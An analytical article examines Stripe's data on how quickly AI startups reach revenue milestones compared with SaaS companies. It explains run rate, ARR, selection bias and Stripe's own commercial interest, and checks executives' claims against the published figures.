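# Stripe's 2026 data on how fast AI startups earn revenue, compared with SaaS companies

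## What are SaaS, recurring revenue and run rate, and what can Stripe see?

AI startups reach a given level of yearly revenue, such as $1 million or $10 million, faster than the previous generation of software companies did. The usual evidence comes from Stripe, which processes online payments for most of the well-known AI startups.

According to Wing VC's *AI growing faster than SaaS* (2024), Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, wrote publicly that year that AI companies were growing "meaningfully faster" than the fastest-growing software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies before them. Two years later, Tedeschi (2026) found in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, an article for Stripe's economics newsletter, that AI companies were still growing faster than other software companies, even at the median. Both claims rely on terms that companies use loosely and on records that cover only some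 of a company's sales.

### How a SaaS company earns money

SaaS is software that a vendor runs on its own servers and updates continually. Customers use it over the internet and pay a monthly or yearly subscription, usually per user, until they cancel. Before SaaS, a business typically bought a licence once and installed the program on its own machines.

Some of these products sell through a website and a free trial, without a salesperson. They usually cost about $10 a month for consumers and $20 to $500 a month for businesses, according to McKenzie's *The SaaS business model*, a guide on Stripe's website. Other products need a sales team to win each customer, and contracts with very large companies or governments start at six figures a year.

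The attraction for investors is that a few numbers go a long way towards predicting the income. McKenzie gives this formula:

revenue = acquisition × conversion × average revenue per user ÷ churn

Acquisition is the number of prospects a company attracts in a month, and conversion is the share of them who start paying. Churn is the share of customers who stop paying in a month. A company that loses 5% of its customers a month keeps each one for 20 months on average, so a new customer who pays $30 a month brings in an average of $600. If the company signs up 100 customers a month, it will level off at 2,000 customers and $60,000 of monthly revenue, because at that size it loses 100 customers a month, as many as it gains.

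Founders who know these figures can sell investors a share of the future income and spend the cash on finding more customers. They can also mostly ignore the cost of providing the service, which McKenzie says is frequently less than 5 to 10% of the extra revenue a customer brings to a SaaS company.

Growth was still usually slow at first. McKenzie's rule of thumb is that a successful company that spends heavily to grow starts with more than $1 million in revenue, triples it each year for two years, then doubles it each year for three. That turns $1 million into $72 million in five years.

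### Recurring revenue, run rate and revenue for the year

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the subscriptions or contracts active on a given date. McKenzie leaves out set-up fees, consulting and other one-off items because a company cannot count on earning them again. When Vercel, which hosts websites and AI applications, passed $200 million in ARR in 2025, The Information calculated that it was earning $16.7 million in subscription revenue a month.

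Run rate is a cruder measure that scales revenue from a recent short period up to a year. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, says the typical method is to multiply the latest month's revenue by 12. This includes all of that month's revenue, whether or not the customers have agreed to buy again.

The revenue in a company's accounts is the amount booked over a period. Accountants record it as the company delivers the service, so a customer who pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription adds $100 to revenue in each of the 12 months.

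A growing company's run rate can be well above its revenue for the year. For example, a company that sells only monthly subscriptions might increase its monthly revenue in equal steps from $1 million in January to $2 million in December. Its revenue for the year would be $18 million, an average of $1.5 million a month. Its run rate in December would be $24 million, or $2 million times 12, which is what it would earn the next year if every month matched December.

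Now suppose that in December it also sells a one-off consulting project for $500,000.

| Measure | Subscriptions only | With the one-off sale |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for the year | $18 million | $18.5 million |
| Run rate (December × 12) | $24 million | $30 million |
| Run rate (last quarter × 4) | $22.9 million | $24.9 million |
| ARR, strictly counted | $24 million | $24 million |

The consulting project adds $500,000 to the year's revenue but $6 million to the December run rate, because the run rate multiplies December's revenue by 12. The choice of measure also affects when a company passes a revenue milestone, which is a fixed level of annualized revenue. This company's run rate passes $20 million in September even without the project, although the company earns $18 million in the whole year.

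Real companies have spikes like this. Willison repeats an anonymous consultant's story about a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, after failing to limit its employees' use. Multiplied by 12, that month's spending would add $6 billion to Anthropic's run rate. In December 2026, OpenAI's finance chief put ChatGPT's advertising run rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday spike, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

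A good week raises a run rate more when the rate is calculated from a shorter period. At the end of August 2026, the Chinese AI developer Zhipu had a run rate of about $1.6 billion based on August's revenue multiplied by 12, and more than $2 billion based on revenue from the last week of August multiplied by 52. Those figures come from 虎嗅网's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about whether ARR should be the key measure of AI companies. Zhipu's rival MiniMax announced a run rate of more than $800 million based on a single week in August, though it had booked $116.6 million in revenue in the first half of the year.

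Fast growth alone can create a wide gap between run rate and booked revenue. Anthropic earned about $4.6 billion in 2025 while its stated run rate passed $9 billion, according to documents that Bloomberg saw and that 董 describes in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*. Its run rate was about $1 billion at the start of that year, according to Stripe's 2026 talk *Inside the AI economy*. A company whose run rate rises from $1 billion to $9 billion over a year earns roughly $5 billion if the run rate rises by the same amount each month, and roughly $3.6 billion if it rises by the same percentage. Anthropic's actual revenue lies between the two, so fast growth is enough to explain the gap.

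Many startups use the label "ARR" for what is really a run rate. Chang (2026) reports in *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* that founders and investors also question whether companies clearly separate active business from contracts that have not yet produced any sales. Even when calculated correctly, ARR may suit AI companies less well than SaaS companies. 虎嗅网 argues that ARR was a fair guide to a SaaS company's next year because customers renewed, found it hard to switch and cost almost nothing extra to serve. By contrast, a business that pays an AI developer by usage can send its requests to a competitor the next day, and each request uses computing power that the developer must pay for.

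### Gross and net revenue

Gross revenue is everything a company bills its customers, before it pays contractors or suppliers. Net revenue is what remains after it pays the contractors. For a company such as Mercor, which supplies AI developers with the work of contractors, gross revenue is much larger than net revenue.

A similar question comes up when a cloud provider such as Amazon sells an AI company's product. If the customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, the AI company can record either $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, or $80 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the first method and that OpenAI uses the second for certain partner sales. Under accounting rules, the choice depends on which party controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the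 product. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. Collins' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) found that Anthropic still uses the first method for cloud-marketplace sales in the papers for its stock market listing.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in October 2026, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). News outlets had been reporting $70 billion, a figure "grossed up" to allow a comparison with Anthropic. Converting Anthropic's revenue to a net figure instead seems to make less difference. A person familiar with the company's finances told Axios that this would reduce its revenue by only about 6 to 10%. Investors who tried to compare the two companies on the same basis decided that they lacked the information to do it accurately,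 董 reports.

### What Stripe is and which sales it sees

Stripe sells software that lets a business take payments online without building its own connections to banks and card networks. Its customers range from early-stage startups to Fortune 500 companies, according to Contrary Research. When someone subscribes to an AI tool by card, the checkout page sends the card details to Stripe. Stripe passes a request through the card network, such as Visa, to the bank that issued the card, and the bank approves or declines it. If the bank approves, the money comes back through the network, and Stripe keeps a fee and pays the rest into the company's account. The next month, the same charge goes through without the customer doing anything. FXC Intelligence counts more than 120 payment methods on Stripe, including cards.

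Stripe records the date and amount of each payment, and any later refund. The first charge shows when a company began to sell, and later charges show its monthly growth. This gives Stripe's data a great advantage over the run rates that startups announce, which depend on the founder's choice of period and definition. Stripe also knows which country the buyer is in, and Tiwari uses this in *Mapping the AI economy* to rank countries by their spending on AI.

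When Stripe published its annual letter for 2025, it said that businesses on its platform took in $1.9 trillion that year, up 34% from 2024 and equal to roughly 1.6% of the world's GDP. It also said that it served more than 5 million businesses directly or through other platforms, "including all of the top AI companies". A letter to investors in August 2026, described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), says that 44 of the companies in the Forbes AI 50 (88%), the magazine's list of leading private AI companies, build on Stripe, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The same letter says that AI and crypto companies' share of Stripe's own revenue had more than doubled in a year, so Stripe has a commercial interest in the success it is measuring.

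Payments differ from revenue, and even more from profit. Stripe's 2026 indices measure incoming payments minus refunds. They do not subtract chargebacks, which are payments that a bank reverses after a cardholder disputes them. A customer who pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription counts as $1,200 that month and nothing afterwards. Money that a company will pass on to contractors counts in full, so the measure is closer to gross revenue than to net. The figures also leave out costs, so a startup that spends $2 on computing for every $1 it charges looks as healthy as one that spends ten cents. Tedeschi (2026) writes in *The SaaSpocalypse was more like a RenaiSaaS* that payment volume "is not a replacement for an income statement".

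Stripe also can't see payments made outside its system. Large corporate customers often pay invoices by bank transfer. Stripe processes some bank-to-bank payments, such as those on UPI, India's real-time payment system, but it misses transfers made outside Stripe. Subscriptions bought inside a phone app usually go through the app store's billing. Cloud marketplaces are probably the largest gap for AI companies. Maia Josebachvili, Stripe's chief revenue officer for AI, says in the 2026 talk that "a lot of people" buy OpenAI or Anthropic through their cloud provider. Those customers pay Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the sales don't appear in the AI company's Stripe account.

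A company can also split its payments among several processors and change the split at any time. Stripe's president, John Collison, told Axios (2026) that Microsoft had moved a "significant fraction" of its payment volume to Stripe. Such a move looks like growth in Stripe's records even if Microsoft's sales haven't increased. Stripe can see nearly all the sales of a young startup that sells only by card from its own website. It sees a smaller share of sales as the company grows and starts selling to large corporations by invoice and through cloud providers.

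## How did Stripe compare AI startups with SaaS companies, and is the comparison fair?

Stripe first compared the revenue growth of AI startups and SaaS companies in a 2024 analysis for the Financial Times. It made a second comparison in its annual letter of February 2025 and repeated the general finding in a report that June. The figures describe the leaders fairly well. The top AI companies of 2024 reached $5 million in yearly revenue sooner than the top SaaS companies of 2018 had. But the figures are much weaker evidence that AI startups in general grow faster, because the leaders of a young industry are bound to have grown quickly.

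### The comparisons of 2024 and 2025

Stripe's AI group was the 100 private AI companies with the highest revenue on its platform at the end of July 2024. Stripe compared them with "promising SaaS start-ups" as of July 2018, according to Indie Hackers' *Stripe*, an article on a website for founders of small online businesses. Wing VC reports that the SaaS group also had 100 companies, but describes the AI group as Stripe's 100 "fastest-growing" AI customers. If Stripe chose the AI companies for their growth, they were certain to look fast. Stripe's later letter ranks companies by revenue, so the Indie Hackers description is more likely to be right.

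The AI companies took a median of 11 months from their first sale to reach $1 million in annualized revenue, and the SaaS companies took 15. The gap was far wider at $30 million, which the AI companies reached in about 20 months and the SaaS companies in well over 60.

The Financial Times published these results in September 2024. Its opening paragraphs, which the nonprofit Lifeboat Foundation reposted under the title *AI start-ups generate money faster than past hyped tech companies*, mention investors' doubts about whether a projected trillion dollars of spending on computing infrastructure would pay off. Stripe's data gave those investors a reason for optimism, and it was often reported with the claim that AI companies were "five times" as fast. Indie Hackers applies that figure to the whole time taken to reach $30 million, although the SaaS companies' 60 months is only three times the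 AI companies' 20. Wing VC applies it to growth from $1 million to $30 million, where it is roughly right, since subtracting the medians leaves about 9 months for the AI companies and at least 45 for the SaaS companies.

Stripe (2025) used a different milestone, $5 million, in its annual letter of 27 February 2025. The top 100 AI companies by revenue on Stripe in 2024 took a median of 24 months to reach it, compared with 37 months for the top 100 SaaS companies by revenue in 2018. The press release, which the financial technology site FF News (2025) carried, gives the same 13-month lead.

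Some retellings, such as TBPN Digest's *Stripe data shows AI companies reaching $100M ARR in 24 months* (2025), replace the $5 million with $100 million. That can't be right, because Stripe wrote in the letter that Cursor, an AI coding assistant, "raced" to more than $100 million in three years. If the median company in the group had needed only two years, Cursor would have been slow by comparison.

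Stripe's *Indexing the AI economy* followed in June 2025. It uses data on payments to the top 100 AI companies and covers their growth, expansion abroad and pricing. In the public summary, Stripe wrote that AI startups reach revenue milestones "much faster" than earlier technology startups, including SaaS companies, but gave no number of months. Readers must provide their contact details to get the full report. Another Stripe marketing page, *How leading AI companies build for rapid growth*, gives the advantage as "over 25%". This is consistent with the 2024 figures for reaching $1 million in revenue, since 11 months is 27% less than 15.

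About ten weeks after the letter, John Collison told Stripe's annual conference that AI companies reached $5 million "in just nine months on average", according to Axios' *Stripe sees AI and stablecoins as the future of commerce* (2025). The letter gave a median of 24 months. Using an average instead of a median can't easily explain the difference. A few very slow companies pull an average up, so the average for the same group would probably have been longer than 24 months. Collison must have used a different group or a different starting point. According to the same article, he also said that many AI companies reach $10 billion within two years. He presumably meant $10 million, since even Anthropic had a run rate of only about $1 billion at the start of 2025.

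In a 2026 podcast interview, Stripe's head of data and AI, Emily Glassberg Sands, said that AI companies reach the $30 million milestone in about 18 months, "three times faster" than the top 100 SaaS companies of 2018 (Every's *Transcript*). She said they also reach $1 million and $5 million "orders of magnitude faster". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, but in Stripe's published medians, the SaaS companies took 1.4 times as long to reach $1 million and 1.5 times as long to reach $5 million.

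### Why $30 million seems to come sooner than $5 million

| Source | Milestone | AI companies | SaaS companies | Which AI companies count | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, September 2024 | $1 million | 11 months | 15 months | 100 with the highest revenue, July 2024 | First sale |
| Financial Times, September 2024 | $30 million | About 20 months | Well over 60 months | The same 100, or those that got there | Probably first sale |
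| Annual letter, February 2025 | $5 million | 24 months | 37 months | Top 100 by revenue, 2024 | Not stated |
| John Collison, May 2025 | $5 million | 9 months (average) | Not given | Not stated | Not stated |
| Emily Glassberg Sands, 2026 | $30 million | About 18 months | About three times as long | Those in the top 100 that got there | Not stated |

The AI companies seem to have taken a median of 24 months to reach $5 million but only about 20 months to reach $30 million. A growing company has to pass $5 million before it reaches $30 million, so this can't happen if the two medians cover the same companies and count from the same starting point.

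The most likely explanation, judging by Sands's wording, is that the time to $30 million leaves out companies that haven't got there yet. She gives it for "the ones that reach $30 million". In an invented example, one company reaches $5 million after 10 months and $30 million after 20. Two others reach $5 million after 24 and 30 months and have not yet reached $30 million. The median time to $5 million is 24 months, because all three companies count, but the median time to $30 million is 20 months, because only the first company counts.

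The SaaS medians don't have this problem. They rise from 15 months to 37 to more than 60, as expected if most of those companies had had time to reach every milestone.

The starting point may also have changed. Stripe did not say in its letter whether it counted from a company's first sale, its founding or something else. If it counted from founding, the 24 months include the time each company spent building a product, which the 2024 figures leave out. The lists of companies may differ too, because the 2024 analysis used one from the end of July and the letter gives only the year. Stripe has published neither list, so an outsider can't tell how much each of these differences affects the comparison.

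The choice of starting point can change a result even when the companies are the same. Suppose two companies begin work on the same day and both reach $1 million 18 months later. One sells a rough version of its product after three months, and the other waits ten months until its product is finished. Counting from the first sale, the first company took 15 months and the second took 8.

Companies that switch to Stripe from another payment processor, as Microsoft did with part of its payments, could also distort the comparison. A company that brought thousands of paying customers with it would seem to have grown from nothing within weeks, and Stripe has not explained how it treats such companies.

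There is no sign that Stripe chose a slow group of SaaS companies to make AI startups look good. McKenzie's rule of thumb provides a rough check: a successful SaaS company triples its revenue each year for two years, then doubles it each year for three. A company that reaches $1 million after 15 months and then follows this rule reaches $5 million after about 33 months and $30 million after about 60. Stripe's SaaS group took a median of 37 months to reach $5 million and well over 60 to reach $30 million, so it was only a little slower than the rule. The check is not fully independent, since McKenzie's guide is on Stripe's website.

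### How picking the top 100 can create a gap

The top 100 companies in a large industry will grow faster than the top 100 in a small one, even if the two industries grow at the same speed. This is a selection effect, a difference caused by how the groups were chosen.

Suppose two industries are identical except that one has 10,000 companies and the other has 2,000. In both, the typical company takes 48 months to reach $1 million. The times follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve) with a spread, or sigma, of 0.6, so about two-thirds of companies take between 26 and 87 months.

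The fastest 100 are the top 1% of the larger industry. The median company among them is therefore at the 0.5% point of the whole distribution, which is 2.58 standard deviations below the middle of the bell curve. Its time is:

48 × e^(−0.6 × 2.58) ≈ 10 months

The fastest 100 companies in the smaller industry are its top 5%. The median company among them is at the 2.5% point, or 1.96 standard deviations below the middle, so its time is about 15 months.

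| | Larger industry | Smaller industry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Median time to $1 million, all companies | 48 months | 48 months |
| Median time, fastest 100 | 10 months | 15 months |
| Slowest of the fastest 100 | 12 months | 18 months |

Someone who saw only the two top 100s would conclude that companies in the larger industry grow much faster, although a founder's chances are the same in both. The result is close to Stripe's 11 and 15 months only because the numbers invented for the example were convenient. Stripe ranked companies by revenue, not speed, and nobody outside Stripe knows how many companies it ranked in 2018 or 2024. The example shows that a bias is possible, but it can't be used to estimate that bias.

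The bias could even favour SaaS. In 2026, Stripe's indices covered nearly 20,000 AI businesses and about 72,000 other SaaS businesses, according to Tedeschi's two articles on them. With industries of those sizes, the same calculation gives a median of 9 months for the top AI companies and 7 months for the top SaaS companies. But Stripe was smaller in 2018, so it may have had far fewer SaaS customers to rank.

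Industry size alone is also unlikely to explain the gap at $30 million. If one industry has five times as many companies as the other, the smaller industry's leaders take about 1.45 times as long, which is similar to Stripe's ratios for $1 million and $5 million. For them to take three times as long, with the same spread and 10,000 AI companies, there could be only about 220 SaaS companies to choose from.

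The ages of the two industries can explain more of the difference. A SaaS company that grew slowly for six years could still have enough revenue to enter the top 100 of 2018, and its slow start would lengthen the group's median. An AI company that began selling in 2023 and grew at the same pace would still have been too small for the top 100 in July 2024, so the AI group had no slow growers of that kind to lengthen its median.

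Suppose five companies start selling in the same month and take 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 months to reach $30 million. After two years, only two have reached it, and their median time is 18 months. After five years, all five have reached it, and the median is 36 months. The median doubles only because it now includes the three slower companies.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, 20 months before the date of Stripe's AI list. Any company that started selling after that and had reached $30 million by the date of the list must have done so in 20 months or less. The median for AI companies was about 20 months. Some AI companies, including OpenAI, had been selling for longer, so this limit did not apply to all of them. SaaS companies had much more time. Stripe launched its payments product in 2010, according to *Stripe*, a profile by Gupta and Segal (2025) for an investment research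 firm, so by July 2018 its records could go back almost eight years.

Wing VC treats 2018 as the start of the SaaS era, which would make the two industries about equally young. That is hard to accept because Salesforce, the best-known SaaS company, was founded in 1999 and had been publicly traded for 14 years by 2018.

A fairer test would start with every company that made its first sale in a given year and calculate the share that reached $30 million within 20 months. Companies that failed or grew slowly would be included, and both industries would be measured over the same period. Stripe did not publish such a figure with either comparison.

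Some of Stripe's other data isn't limited to successful companies. Stripe reports that 20% of startups using Atlas, its service for setting up a company, charged a customer within 30 days in 2025, up from 8% in 2020. This figure counts all Atlas startups, whether or not they succeeded, but it isn't specific to AI and measures how soon startups receive a first payment, not how soon they reach $1 million. The AI index that Stripe launched in November 2026 better addresses the concern about selecting only successful companies, because it includes a median for thousands of ordinary AI businesses.

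Comparing the top 100 companies in each group is useful to investors who care mainly about the leaders, since a few big successes usually bring in most of a venture capital fund's profit. But an investor who can't tell in advance which companies will be in the top 100 also needs to know how many others tried.

### Inflation, missing sales and the years between

Stripe does not mention adjusting these comparisons for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 25% between July 2018 and July 2024, so an AI company would have to reach $1.25 million to match a SaaS company's $1 million. A company that triples its revenue every year grows by 25% in less than two and a half months, and a faster-growing company needs less time. Inflation might therefore account for half of the four-month gap at $1 million, but it makes little difference to the 13-month gap at $5 million.

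Sales outside Stripe could matter more, because they make a company reach each milestone later in Stripe's records. The SaaS companies of 2018 would look slower than they were if they made more of their sales outside Stripe than the AI companies of 2024 did. If the AI companies took every payment through Stripe and a typical SaaS company tripled its revenue each year, the SaaS company would have to take about 31% of its revenue elsewhere to appear four months late, which is the whole gap at $1 million. It would have to take about 70% elsewhere to appear 13 months late.

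A SaaS company with a sales team could plausibly take 31% of its revenue outside Stripe. A share of 70% is less plausible for the typical company in the group, because Stripe ranked companies by revenue on its own platform, and one that took most of its money elsewhere would have struggled to get in. Stripe's data also miss some of the AI companies' sales, such as those through cloud providers, which has the opposite effect on the comparison, especially at $30 million.

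The data left out some AI companies. According to the 2025 letter, 39 of the companies in the Forbes AI 50 were Stripe customers and the other 11 did not yet sell anything online. Years of research before a company's first sale do not slow the AI median, because that time is not counted.

The market also changed for everyone in the six years between the two groups. Wing VC points out that AI startups arrived after the COVID-19 pandemic, when businesses had got used to working and buying online. Other software startups have sped up as well. Stripe's revenue index for US software startups rose from about 100 in January 2020 to about 1,400 in late 2025, or about 1,100 without the AI startups, according to PPC Land's *US software startups accelerate ahead of Europe, Stripe data shows*. Unless the index follows a fixed set of companies, part of that rise comes from startups joining Stripe. Even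 so, an elevenfold increase without AI startups suggests that AI doesn't explain everything that changed after 2018. Stripe has also reported that new businesses on its platform in 2025, across all industries, grew around 50% faster than those of 2024.

The older comparisons can't separate the effect of selling AI from the effect of starting a company in the 2020s. The best way to avoid this problem is to compare AI companies with other software companies over the same months, as Stripe's 2026 indices do.

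Comparing revenue also leaves out costs. Sands told the Financial Times that AI companies, unlike earlier software companies, "pay substantial compute costs out of the gates". If an AI company keeps 60 cents of each dollar after such costs and a SaaS company keeps 90 cents, the AI company needs $1.5 million in revenue to have as much left as the SaaS company has from $1 million. Indie Hackers says many of the AI companies in the comparison were losing money. An AI company can therefore reach a revenue milestone sooner than a SaaS company without having built an equally valuable business, though this doesn't make the revenue figures wrong.

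### Stripe's interest in the result

Stripe takes a small cut of the sales it processes for OpenAI and Anthropic, and AI helped lift its own revenue to $6.8 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Stripe Harnesses AI Billing Deals to Diversify Payments Empire* (2026). Stripe also wants to sell these companies other products, such as billing, invoicing and tax software.

The growth figures help Stripe sell that software. The last chapter of *Indexing the AI economy* is about how to start and grow an AI business with Stripe. The page with the "over 25%" claim presents Stripe's billing tools as part of the reason companies such as ElevenLabs and Runway could grow so quickly. Tiwari's analysis of AI spending by country ends by inviting readers to get in touch about "the right infrastructure" for expanding abroad.

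Stripe's owners benefit too. In February 2026, the company used one press release to announce its annual letter and an offer to buy employees' shares. The offer valued Stripe at $159 billion, up from $91.5 billion a year earlier, Axios reports. Stripe has also invested heavily in AI. In August 2026, Axios put the price of its latest AI acquisition at more than $8 billion, mostly in Stripe stock.

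None of this suggests that Stripe made up any payments. SaaS companies are also its customers, and its economists publish unflattering results too, such as Tedeschi's finding that the typical AI business grows much more slowly than the total. Stripe's interest is more likely to affect which numbers it promotes and how it words them. Stripe describes the companies behind its median times to $1 million and $5 million. Executives made the more dramatic claims, such as nine months to $5 million or "orders of magnitude", on a stage or a podcast, and those claims don't match Stripe's published figures.

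## What did Stripe report in 2026 about how fast new companies earn revenue?

Between February and August 2026, Stripe mostly published figures on new businesses of all kinds. These businesses were earning money sooner than those that had started a year or more earlier. Few of the figures separate AI companies from the rest, and many are ratios without the underlying counts. Stripe's main releases that year did not repeat its timed comparison of AI and SaaS companies. Emily Glassberg Sands returned to that comparison, but only in a podcast interview. The indices that Tedeschi introduced in the autumn compare growth rates, not the time to a milestone.

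### The annual letter of February 2026

In its annual letter, published on 24 February, Stripe reported that the new businesses of 2025 grew about 50% faster than those of 2024, and that twice as many reached $10 million in ARR within three months of launch. Both figures cover every new business on the platform, whether or not it sells AI, and 57% of the 2025 group are outside the United States. In *More startups are hitting $10M ARR in 3 months than ever before*, Bort (2026) attributed such sudden growth to AI. That may be true of most of these companies, but Stripe did not say how many of them sell AI.

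Stripe also didn't publish the number of companies that reached $10 million so quickly in either year, so the doubling could be a rise from 5 to 10 or from 500 to 1,000. If there were 15 such companies over the two years, and each was equally likely to appear in either year, the second year would have 10 or more of them about 15% of the time by chance, while a split of 500 and 1,000 would practically never happen by chance.

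The number of fast starters should be compared with the number of companies that joined Stripe, because many more joined in 2025 than in any earlier year. If 50% more companies joined than in 2024 and the number of fast starters doubled, a new company's chance of being one would have risen by only a third.

ARR is an annualized rate, so a company with $10 million in ARR after three months is earning only about $833,000 a month and may have taken in little more than that since its launch. Stripe did not say whether it counted only subscriptions or multiplied all of a month's payments by 12.

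"50% faster" is vague too. It could mean that the monthly growth rate was 50% higher, for example 15% instead of 10%, which would leave the businesses of 2025 about 70% ahead of those of 2024 after a year. Or it could mean that they took in 50% more money over the same number of months. The figure is an average, according to the reading of the letter in *Stripe's 2025 annual letter* (2026), an episode of Stripe's podcast Cheeky Pint, so a few very large successes could account for much of it.

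Stripe's founders asked in the letter whether 2025 was an anomaly. Their best guess was that it began a longer acceleration, helped by large language models. They noted that developers released 60% more iOS apps in December 2025 than in December 2024. Uploads of code to GitHub, where programmers store and share their work, rose 41% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, after growing by 10 to 12% in earlier years. These figures show that people are making more software, but they don't measure whether anyone pays for it.

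### Startups that incorporated through Atlas

Stripe has published more detail about companies that use Atlas to incorporate. About 23,000 did so in 2025, when the share that charged a customer within 30 days reached 20%. (The summary on the podcast's page wrongly has 20% of new businesses reaching $10 million in ARR within 30 days.) In its review of the year, Stripe compared the startups of 2025 with those of 2024:

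| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first payment, among startups paid within three months | 38 days | 34 days |
| Time to $100,000 in revenue, among startups that got there within six months | 121 days | 108 days |
| Share that raised money within three months | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Share of founders who said they were building an AI startup | 33% | 42% |

Stripe acknowledges that part of the faster start came from a change to Atlas. Until January 2025, founders needed a US tax number before they could take payments through Atlas, and those outside the country could wait up to five months for one. Atlas then began letting founders charge customers as soon as they had incorporated.

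The change doesn't as easily explain why the startups also earned more. Revenue in the first six months rose 39% at the median, 18% at the 10th percentile, and 52% at the 90th, widening the gap between the highest and lowest earners. Stripe didn't give dollar amounts, so readers can't tell how much the typical startup earned.

According to the annual letter, the number of startups that reached $100,000 within six months rose 56%, while Atlas incorporations rose 41%. After accounting for the larger number of startups, the share reaching $100,000 therefore rose by only roughly 11%. Collison confirms in *Atlas Year* that the share grew, but doesn't say what it was.

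The share of startups that raised money early fell from 3.1% to 2.2%, but the number that did so was almost exactly the same in both years because there were 41% more startups. This fits data Stripe cites from Carta, a company that keeps ownership records for startups, which shows little change in the number of very early investments in the first half of 2025. The growth in new companies seems to have come from those that started without early funding.

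In a later Atlas study, *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, Carey (2026) found that the median startup with a single founder earned 23% less in its first six months in 2025 than the median one did a year earlier, while revenue at the top decile rose 19%. The drop in the median is hard to reconcile with the 39% rise in the median for all Atlas startups, since solo founders now set up most of the corporations formed through Atlas. Either revenue grew enormously at startups with several founders or the two studies count different startups, and Stripe has not explained which.

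Carey also provides one of the year's few comparisons between AI startups and others of the same age. Among solo-founded startups that incorporated in 2022 and 2023, those whose products depend on AI models had earned almost twice as much as the rest after two years. The AI startups were ahead from about the middle of the range up to the 95th percentile, but revenue at the 99th was nearly the same in both groups, so a few very high earners did not create the gap. The study covers only startups with at least two years of revenue data, so it leaves out those that failed early. The comparison group also isn't limited to SaaS companies.

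If AI startups in general earn twice as much as others, the rise in their share from 33% to 42% would lift average revenue by about 7%. Comparing this with the 39% rise is rough, because the 39% is a change in the median. But it suggests that the startups of 2025 earned more mainly because one or both kinds did better than similar startups did the year before, and less because a larger share of them were AI startups.

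### The top AI companies at Sessions 2026

At the end of April, at Stripe's annual conference, Sessions, Maia Josebachvili said that "the top AI companies" had grown by 120% in 2025 and by 175% so far in 2026. She described the second figure as nearly tripling in a year, so it is probably a yearly rate, such as early 2026 compared with early 2025. If the companies had grown by 175% in four months, the pace would be about 21-fold a year.

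In the talk, Stripe did not define the top companies or say how many there were. It also didn't say whether the percentages describe the median company or the group's total revenue, which OpenAI and Anthropic could dominate. The growth rate can also depend on when Stripe chose the group. If two companies each earn $10 million in one year, and the next year one earns $30 million and the other $5 million, their combined revenue has grown by 75%. But a list of top companies made in the second year might include only the first, which grew by 200%. The apparent acceleration from 120% to 175% could therefore come partly from a change in the list.

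Josebachvili's most striking examples were not Stripe's measurements at all. She introduced each as something the company had reported, announced or shared:

- Lovable, whose product builds apps from written instructions, reported $100 million after eight months and $400 million eight months later.
- Cursor announced a run rate of $1 billion in under two years and $2 billion three months after that.
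- Anthropic went from nothing in January 2023 to $1 billion two years later, and had a run rate of $30 billion by the time of the talk.

Josebachvili called Lovable's $100 million "revenue", but *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) gives it as annual recurring revenue (ARR), so Lovable had not yet taken in that much.

The examples also count from different starting points. Stripe wrote in its February 2025 letter that Cursor took three years to pass $100 million, but according to the talk, Cursor reached $1 billion in under two. For the letter, Stripe must have counted from an earlier date, perhaps Cursor's founding. Replit, which sells programming tools, was almost a decade old when Josebachvili said it was aiming for $1 billion in ARR "in Year 1". She was evidently counting from its switch to AI products.

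Stripe can directly measure some of what the talk covers, including AI purchases made through Link, its service for saving payment details. The number of consumers who bought AI products through Link rose from just under 6 million to more than 14 million in a year. The heaviest buyers spent $371 a month, up from $140. But Link also grew from more than 200 million users in February to 300 million in August, so some of the new AI customers may just be new to Link.

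Patrick Collison opened the conference with a chart that Stripe had never shown in public. According to Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote*, the chart plotted how many new businesses launched on Stripe each month since 2019. The number jumped early in the pandemic and never fell back, then began to climb steeply at the start of 2026. Collison did not say the numbers aloud.

### The share that reach $1 million within a year

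In June, Stripe's economists published a figure that avoids several of these problems. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026) calculates the share of businesses going live on Stripe in a given year that took in $1 million within their first 12 months. The share for 2025 was about 30% higher than for 2023 and about three times as high as for 2019.

This is close to the fair test that the AI and SaaS comparison lacked, and a rise in the number of businesses doesn't inflate it. But it combines AI and other businesses, so it can't show which of them sped up.

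AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because much of it had happened by 2023. If the share tripled between the 2019 and 2025 groups and rose 30% after 2023, it must have risen about 2.3-fold between 2019 and 2023, which is roughly 23% a year before 2023 and 14% a year afterwards. The 2023 group included some of the first startups to follow ChatGPT, but most of the earlier rise probably has other causes, such as the pandemic or established companies switching to Stripe.

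The 2025 figure is less certain than the others because businesses that went live in the second half of that year had less than 12 months of sales when the article appeared on 22 June 2026. If the economists included these businesses, the true increase since 2023 is larger than 30%; otherwise, the figure covers only businesses that went live in the first half of 2025.

### The August letter and the "singularity"

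On 19 August, Stripe (2026) told its investors it had decided that 1 January "marked the beginning of the singularity". The word usually refers to a point at which AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can predict what follows, but Stripe used it to mean a large change in long-run trends. Its one example was a "huge increase" in the rate at which people start companies. It gave no figure for the increase.

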